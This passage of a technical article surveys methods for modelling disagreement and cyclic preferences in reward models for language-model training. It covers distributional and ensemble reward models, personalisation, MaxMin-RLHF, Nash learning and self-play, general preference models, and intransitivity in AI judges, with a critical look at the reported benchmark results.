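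For most purposes, the method then averages the ratings into one score, so a response with even chances of a 1 and a 9 scores the same as one certain to get a 5. The distribution still helped in training, as switching the same model to the Bradley-Terry loss lowered its benchmark results by 1.1% to 2.1%. Adding labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" cut the calibration error from 10.6% to 5.2%. The calibration test compared the model's confidence with one correct label per response, so it doesn't show whether the spread of ratings matches human disagreement.

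Wang, He and colleagues (2026) checked the distributions in *Diffusion Reward Models* against repeated human judgments. Their model starts with random numbers and refines each into a score in small steps, so it can produce a distribution of any shape. The distributions had more peaks where people disagreed more. When the data contain only comparisons, however, the researchers have to invent target scores, always placing the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one. The distance between peaks is therefore a poor measure of how much people care.

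### An ensemble that splits as raters do

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues combine several reward models, with weights that add up to 1. Each model gives each response a single score. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the models that prefer A equals the share of raters who prefer A. The error is the squared difference between that weight and that share, averaged over pairs.

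Each model scores both responses in a pair, so the ensemble can represent unanimous support for an improved version of a divisive response. It can also reproduce the two-to-one cycle exactly, with three equally weighted models that rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. It can't reproduce a cycle in which each preference holds 90% of the time, for the same reason that one person's changing rankings can't.

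Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known percentages. But if every rater has a consistent ranking, some ensemble of k models has an error of at most 1/(4k), however many raters there are. Suppose an ensemble gives equal weight to the rankings of k randomly drawn raters. If a share p of all raters prefers A, the share in the sample has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average error over all possible samples is therefore within the limit, so at least one sample must be too. With 8 models the limit is 0.031, a typical miss of 18 percentage points, and with 25 models it is 0.01, a typical miss of 10 points.

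To build an ensemble in practice, Halpern and colleagues train one reward model on the raters' percentages, then train each new model on the errors that remain. If 75% of raters prefer A and the first model picks A, the ensemble overstates support for A by 25 points, which pushes the next model towards B. They readjust the models' weights in the ensemble after each addition.

They tested ensembles of up to eight models on four datasets, three of human judgments and one of judgments by reward models. Two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single score on all four datasets. But they treated the single score as a yes-or-no vote, which predicts that either everyone or no one prefers A. If people split 73–27, that vote has a squared error of at least 0.27², or 0.073, while Bradley-Terry scores with a gap of 1 have almost none. The result therefore doesn't show that an ensemble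 predicts the percentage of people who prefer A better than an ordinary reward model does.

An ensemble that matches every pair can also still fail to match people's favourites. If half of raters rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly and nobody's favourite is B. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, but then nobody's favourite is A.

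### Inferring what kind of user is asking

A developer who knows that people are split still doesn't know what a particular user wants. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tries to infer this from a few of the user's own comparisons.

An encoder turns these comparisons into a distribution over possible summaries of the user's taste, each a short list of numbers. The reward model takes one of these summaries along with the response and produces a score for that kind of user. Training adjusts both parts to predict the user's other choices, with a penalty that keeps the distribution close to a standard bell curve. The method requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person, which anonymous comparisons lack, but it doesn't require names or demographic data.

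In one test, each simulated user chose responses by either helpfulness or honesty. A single score predicted 47% of their choices, distributional preference learning 50% and the personalised model 76%. With four types of user and a smaller language model, the figures were 53%, 53% and 61%. The researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed, which left little for an unpersonalised score to learn. Real people are harder to predict, and personal information barely helped in the study by Chen and colleagues.

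Poddar and colleagues also found that scores for different users were on very different scales. To fix this, they replaced each score with the probability that the user would prefer the response to others in the data. This puts everyone's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 but removes any difference in how much users care.

### From a distribution to a decision

Most ways of using a distribution still end in one score for each response:

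| Use | What the language model trains on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The mean | One score for everyone |
| Avoid bad outcomes | A low quantile | One score for everyone |
| Protect the worst-off group | The score of the group that is currently worst off | One model for everyone |
| Personalise | A score for each type of user | One score per response for each type |
| Vary the responses | Several scores, with a separate language model for each | Several possible responses |

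*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to protect the worst-off group of raters. The method assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. At each step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average score and trains the language model on that group's score, so the language model still trains on one number at a time. *MPO* (2025) shows that choosing the lowest-scoring group is equivalent to using a weighted sum of the groups' scores, with the weights always chosen to make the sum as small as possible.

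In a small experiment, 80% of simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single score produced positive but long reviews, while the MaxMin method produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because one response can satisfy both groups.

A larger test used GPT-4 to play the raters. A single reward model correctly predicted 70% of one group's choices when the two groups were equal in size, but only 42% when that group was outnumbered ten to one. Chakraborty and colleagues then compared trained language models with the original one. With equal groups, the model trained with MaxMin won 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60% by the other's, while the one trained on a single score won 56% and 52%. The test used only 50 prompts, so the differences are uncertain.

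Like the low quantile, the MaxMin method depends on where each group's scale starts. Subtracting 5 from all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices but could make that group the worst off at every step, so someone has to decide how to line up the groups' scales. The method also ignores group size, so a tiny group that is hard to please can determine what everyone else gets.

Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate language model on each reward model in their ensemble. A system could then show the user several responses, merge them into one, pick the model that suits the user's stated preferences, or choose a model at random according to the weights. Random choice keeps responses varied, which is useful for fiction or brainstorming, but it can please fewer users. If 73% of people prefer A and 27% prefer B, always sending A pleases 73% of users, while sending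 A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time pleases only 61%. Halpern and colleagues also caution against mirroring the population on highly contested issues, where a neutral answer may be safer.

### The risks of personalising

Personalised scores avoid many of these compromises. If the admissions chatbot can identify low-income students, it can tell them about the grant without bothering anyone else. But a few comparisons about tone or length may not reveal a student's income.

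Mistakes about a user's type can also be common. Suppose there are two types with opposite tastes, and people pick the response they like less one time in five, roughly the rate implied by the repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. A system that asks each user three questions and infers their type from the majority of the answers will misclassify about 10% of users and give them responses suited to the opposite taste.

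Inferring a user's preferences correctly carries risks too. Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation could reinforce biases, create echo chambers and increase polarisation, which is one reason they keep their ensembles small. A score that accurately predicts what a user likes will reward flattery if the user likes flattery, and false claims if the user already believes them.

Personalisation is also the wrong response to a reward model's own uncertainty. A developer who mistook uncertainty about the drug dose for a difference in taste could end up recommending different doses to different users.

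## Can a model be trained on comparisons without any score?

A personalised reward model still scores each response separately and compares two responses by subtracting one score from the other. A pairwise preference model reads the prompt and both responses together and directly outputs the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. It can therefore learn that two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

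Each of the three responses loses to another, so these probabilities alone don't determine what a language model should write. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed deciding this with a game between two language models.

### Learning from pairs

Munos and colleagues suggest starting with an ordinary language model and asking it which of two responses is better. Developers then fine-tune it on raters' picks, using the same kind of loss as for a reward model. Nothing forces its output to be a difference between two scores. If developers did impose that form, they would be back to the Bradley-Terry model, as *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out. (That paper trains on a weighted network of comparisons, which can also hold cycles.)

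A pairwise model has more to learn, since a large set of responses contains far more pairs than responses, but what it learns depends less on which responses are in the data. In the two-to-one cycle, for example, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores are equal. If a reworded copy of A is added and all four responses are equally common, A's share of wins stays at 50%. B usually loses to A and is now compared with two versions of it, so B's share falls to 46%. C usually beats A, so its share rises to 54%. The reward model now ranks C first, only because of the added copy. A pairwise model with enough data learns the same probabilities as before.

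Munos and colleagues expect this to help when developers alternate between collecting comparisons and training. Developers have to refit a reward model each time the language model's responses change, while a pairwise model can retain what it has learned and build on it. They concede that, with limited data, a pairwise model will still be less accurate on the kinds of pairs that were rare in its training data.

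### Rock-paper-scissors

In the game, two players each choose a language model. Both models answer the same prompt and a random rater picks the better response. Each player wants the model with the best guarantee against any opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

Here π and π′ are the two language models. No model can guarantee more than 1/2, because the opponent could choose the same one. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some model guarantees 1/2, though it may have to choose its responses at random. If both players use such a model, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

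The two-to-one cycle is a noisy version of rock-paper-scissors. A model that always writes A loses two-thirds of the time to one that always writes C. A model that writes each response a third of the time can't lose on average to any opponent. An opponent that always writes A faces A, B and C equally often and wins 50%, 67% and 33% of those comparisons, for an average of 50%. Always writing B or always writing C also wins 50%. Any other mix loses on average to some opponent. If a model writes A half the time and B and C a quarter each, an opponent that always writes C wins 54% of the time.

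Social choice theorists call this solution a maximal lottery. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls it a minimax winner or a von Neumann winner, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also uses "von Neumann winner".

When the three majorities differ in size, the mix is uneven and can favor a response that doesn't have the highest average win rate. Suppose 55% prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to how far the majority between the other two exceeds 50%, so B gets 75% and A and C get 12.5% each. Yet C has the highest average win rate, at 62.5%, and Bradley-Terry training would rank it first. C's large majority over A has little effect in the game because a sensible opponent seldom writes A. But a user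 has no opponent, and someone who wants the response that does best on average could reasonably prefer C.

The maximal lottery has some attractive properties. If a reworded copy of A is added, the two versions share A's probability and the other responses keep theirs. Swamy and colleagues note that if two groups of raters separately lead to the same mix, pooling their data leads to it as well. If every rater has a consistent ranking and prefers A to some worse version of it, the worse version gets zero probability. This is because A beats every other response at least as often as the worse version does, so moving probability from the worse version to A always helps.

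The mix also changes gradually as the population changes. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three equally large groups of people have preferences that form a cycle, with each response beating the next by two to one. If one group shrinks to 30.3% of the population and the others grow to 34.8% each, a fully trained reward-based model writes a single response every time. The maximal lottery moves from equal thirds to 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3%.

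### When does the solution mix responses?

Liu and colleagues analyze the case where no two responses tie and training has no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They prove that if one response beats each of the others by majority, the solution always produces that response. Otherwise, the solution chooses randomly among at least three responses.

Liu and colleagues present this as a way of preserving minority preferences, but it does so only in a limited sense. If 51% of people prefer A to B and those are the only responses, the solution is to always write A, and the other 49% never get the response they prefer. With an exact tie, every mix solves the game, including always writing A. The solution has to mix only when preferences form a cycle, and a large minority doesn't create a cycle by itself. Liu and colleagues expect mixing to be the norm because overall winners become rare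 as the number of responses grows, but that result concerned small panels of raters drawn from a population with no cycle.

Dropping the score also doesn't help people with strong needs. In the college admissions example, the solution still leaves out the Pell Grant information because most users prefer the response without it.

Munos and colleagues show that winning comparisons and maximising the average score can conflict even when Bradley-Terry scores fit the preferences perfectly. Suppose one language model always writes responses that score 1, while another writes responses that score 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 2 against 1, but raters prefer the first model's response about 58% of the time. If the scores measure value, and a 10 is advice that saves someone's life, the second model is better. If they only reflect how often raters agree, winning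 more comparisons is the safer goal.

### One question, several answers

Random choice seems wrong for many requests. Two people who ask the same question about a drug could unknowingly get different advice from the same system.

Language models already choose their words at random, and people don't mind when two users get different poems, which partly answers the objection to randomness. The maximal lottery also needs to randomize between responses only where majority preferences conflict. If most raters prefer correct advice about a dose to each alternative, the lottery always selects that advice.

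That reply fails when the conflicting responses recommend different things. A developer could then pick one response and always use it, as a reward model trained to its limit would. In the two-to-one cycle, though, two-thirds of raters would prefer some other response to the one picked. For medical advice, consistency may matter more than that majority's preference, but the comparisons can't show whether it does, because raters judge one pair at a time and never see what other users receive.

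### A score that moves

In practice, training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one solution, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies with a "quantal response equilibrium" from economics. The solution satisfies

new probability = old probability × e^(win rate/β), rescaled to add up to one

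β is the strength of the penalty, as in the formula behind DPO, but a win rate replaces the score. This win rate is the chance that the response beats one sampled from the solution itself.

So this kind of training does use a single number for each response, its win rate against the opponent. That number changes during training because the opponent changes along with the language model. If the opponent were fixed, the win rate would be an ordinary score, and the method would be ordinary reinforcement learning.

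The penalty also keeps some variety where the unpenalised solution has none. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, and the starting model writes each half the time. The win rates of A and B differ by 0.1 against any mix of the two. The solution writes A 73% of the time with β at 0.1, and almost always with β at 0.01. Even a unanimous preference has a limited effect because win rates can't differ by more than 1, whereas unanimous preferences push Bradley-Terry scores apart without limit.

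### Keeping the training stable

Training two models against each other has a reputation for instability, and it requires memory for both. Swamy and colleagues prove that one model is enough, because two identical players that start the same way in a symmetric game receive the same feedback and make the same changes. Their method, self-play preference optimization, has the model write several responses to a prompt, compares them in pairs, and uses each response's share of wins as its reward.

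The proof guarantees only that the *average* of all the models produced during training approaches the solution. The latest model might keep cycling between responses. If it mostly writes A, C has the best win rate against it, so training moves it towards C, then B, then A again. Averaging many language models would mean storing them all.

Munos and colleagues address this with Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model. They prove that the latest model itself then approaches the penalised solution. After T steps, its divergence from the solution is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)), where β is the strength of the penalty, so the bound falls slowly when the penalty is weak. With β at 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 takes about 8,000 steps. Each step adjusts the probability of every possible response exactly, which no one can do with a real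 language model, so the practical version only approximates the algorithm.

Munos and colleagues tried the practical version on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The best Nash-MD model, whose opponent had a 12.5% weight on the starting model, beat a model trained with a reward model 59.8% of the time. A model trained by pure self-play beat the reward-trained model 48.9% of the time, and one trained against the fixed starting model beat it 14.8% of the time. The researchers say they wanted to show how their approach can be put into practice, not that it is superior, so they didn't look for the best settings for each method. They add that a full comparison would also have to consider the quality of the learned preference and reward models.

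Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on simulated movement tasks, not language models. When they created cyclic preferences by combining groups with different goals, training with a reward model always settled on one fixed behaviour, while self-play consistently found the mix of behaviours. Both results fit the theory, but the researchers had to build cycles into the test for the difference to appear.

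### Points on a circle

Reading every pair of responses is expensive. The General Preference Model, introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoids most of the cost by reading each response once and converting it into a short list of numbers, called a vector. The simplest version has two numbers per response, x and y, and calculates

log odds of preferring A to B = x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B)

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, a property called skew-symmetry. The model therefore can't favour a response for being listed first, as models that read two responses in sequence often do. Comparing every pair among 64 responses takes 64 passes through a large neural network and 2,016 trivial multiplications.

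The two numbers are a response's coordinates in a plane, and a response is more likely than not to beat any response less than half a turn ahead of it around the origin. If A, B and C are a third of a turn apart, each at a distance of 0.89 from the origin, the formula reproduces the two-to-one cycle, with log odds of 0.69 for A over B, B over C and C over A. If y is 1 for every response, the formula becomes x(A) − x(B), and the model is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with x as the score.

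With longer vectors, the model adds up the results from several such surfaces. With enough surfaces, it can match any set of preference probabilities in which no preference is unanimous. Another component weights each surface according to the prompt.

The General Preference Model correctly predicted 100% of the preferences in artificial cycles, which its developers built from separate grades for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. Bradley-Terry models correctly predicted between 50% and 63%. No score could have exceeded 67%, because a ranking can match only two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the result mainly confirms the mathematics.

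### Putting the score back

A single surface has trouble representing a common situation, in which A, B and C form a cycle and D beats all three. D would need all three to be less than half a turn ahead of it, but A, B and C are spread around the full turn because they form a cycle.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, solve this by adding an ordinary score:

log odds of preferring A to B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic term

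The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model uses a General Preference Model as its cyclic term, and D can win simply by having a high score. The design resembles the Hodge decomposition, except that a neural network learns both the score and the cyclic term.

They also claim that vectors of any fixed length will fail for some cycle with a dominant response. Their proof is less general than it sounds, because it fixes the cycle's vectors in advance. With two surfaces, one could put the same cycle on the first and use the second to place D above it. The stronger argument for the hybrid is its performance in a test with artificial cycles and a dominant response, where it learned faster and ended up more accurate than the General Preference Model.

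Huang and colleagues then trained all three kinds of model on the same 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, which mostly asks a model to pick the best of four responses:

| Model | Numbers per response | Accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy with Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1 | 70.10% | 55.93% |
| General Preference Model | 2 | 70.08% | 55.32% |
| General Preference Model | 4 | 69.69% | 56.40% |
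| Hybrid | 2 + 1 | 70.95% | 57.63% |
| Hybrid | 4 + 1 | 70.67% | 57.12% |

With the larger base model, the hybrid beats a plain score by 0.85 points. It scored almost four points higher on factual accuracy but more than four points lower on mathematics. Huang and colleagues emphasise its lead on questions with several equally good answers, 74.51% to 73.53%. All the results on that part are multiples of 1/102, so the lead appears to be a single question. Small design changes affected the results as much as the cyclic term did. Removing a limit on vector length lowered one version of the hybrid to 69.98%, below Bradley-Terry, and raised the other to 71.25%, the best result.

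*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reported that vectors of two numbers beat a single score by 5.5 points with Gemma-2B on the original RewardBench. When Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison, the lead shrank to 1.2 points, mainly because the single-score Bradley-Terry model did much better than before.

These benchmarks have designated right answers, and a single score can rank right answers above wrong ones. A higher result therefore suggests that the extra numbers help a network learn, but it isn't evidence that the preferences behind the benchmark are cyclic.

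### Do the language models get better?

A better test is to train a language model with each method, as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* did. After three rounds of the paper's own training method with a small preference model, the language model trained with the General Preference Model won 48.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 44.2% for the one trained with Bradley-Terry scores. But its responses were 20% longer, and after a correction for length its win rate was 37.7%, against 42.2% with Bradley-Terry scores.

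Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for three rounds of self-play. Before training, it won 33.1% on AlpacaEval with the length correction. The results afterwards depended on the size of the preference model, here 2 or 8 billion adjustable weights:

| Source of preferences | AlpacaEval, 2B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena-Hard, 2B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 40.1% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
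| General Preference Model | 40.3% | 41.1% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| Hybrid | 43.0% | 40.6% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Hybrid with changing weights | 44.8% | 41.9% | 46.8% | 44.7% |

The hybrid did clearly better with the small preference model and only slightly better with the large one. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the version with changing weights and the large preference model fell from 8.07 to 7.86 out of 10. Strangely, the best AlpacaEval result came from training with the small preference model, which was 13 points less accurate than the large one on RewardBench 2. Accuracy on that benchmark is evidently a poor guide to how well a preference model trains a language model.

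The changing weights complicate the case for the cyclic term, because the best training relied mostly on the score. Huang and colleagues start with a weight of 2 on the score and 0 on the cyclic term, then phase the cyclic term in. By the third and last round, the weights are 1.58 and 0.42, so the cyclic term never reaches half of its normal weight of 1. Reversing the schedule, so that the cyclic term came first, lowered the AlpacaEval result with the large preference model from 41.9% to 38.7%.

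A further test used the small preference models to train Gemma-2-9B, a somewhat larger language model. Gemma scored 52.2% on AlpacaEval when trained with the hybrid and 48.8% when trained with Bradley-Terry. Language models judged all these comparisons. One person checked 500 of the AlpacaEval pairs and agreed with the judge on 442.

### Cycles in AI judges

Developers often use a language model to judge which response is better, and a pairwise method will learn any cycles in the judge's preferences. Some of these cycles are artefacts. For example, a judge might pick whichever response comes first when two are close in quality. If A appears before B, B before C, and C before A, its choices form a cycle caused only by the order of presentation.

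Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this kind of inconsistency occurs. They had two OpenAI models compare responses from sets of three language models, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when the three models were similar in quality. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% whatever the models' quality. Random choices would be inconsistent 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo may barely have been able to tell the responses apart.

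As with human raters, mistakes alone can produce cycles, so these rates don't establish that either judge has stable circular preferences. Xu and colleagues found that presentation order caused many of the inconsistencies but not all, so averaging over both orders is a partial remedy. The skew-symmetric formula builds the same correction into the General Preference Model. Neither would remove a cycle caused by, for example, a judge that rewards length in one comparison and formatting in the next. A single score would remove that cycle, but it would also remove any real cycle in the same data.

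When Xu and colleagues averaged the judgments over all prompts, they found no cycles among the 20 language models they compared. But the strength of the preferences was inconsistent enough that the ranking depended on which model was the common opponent. They therefore compared every model with every other and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the results, which raised the ranking's correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.
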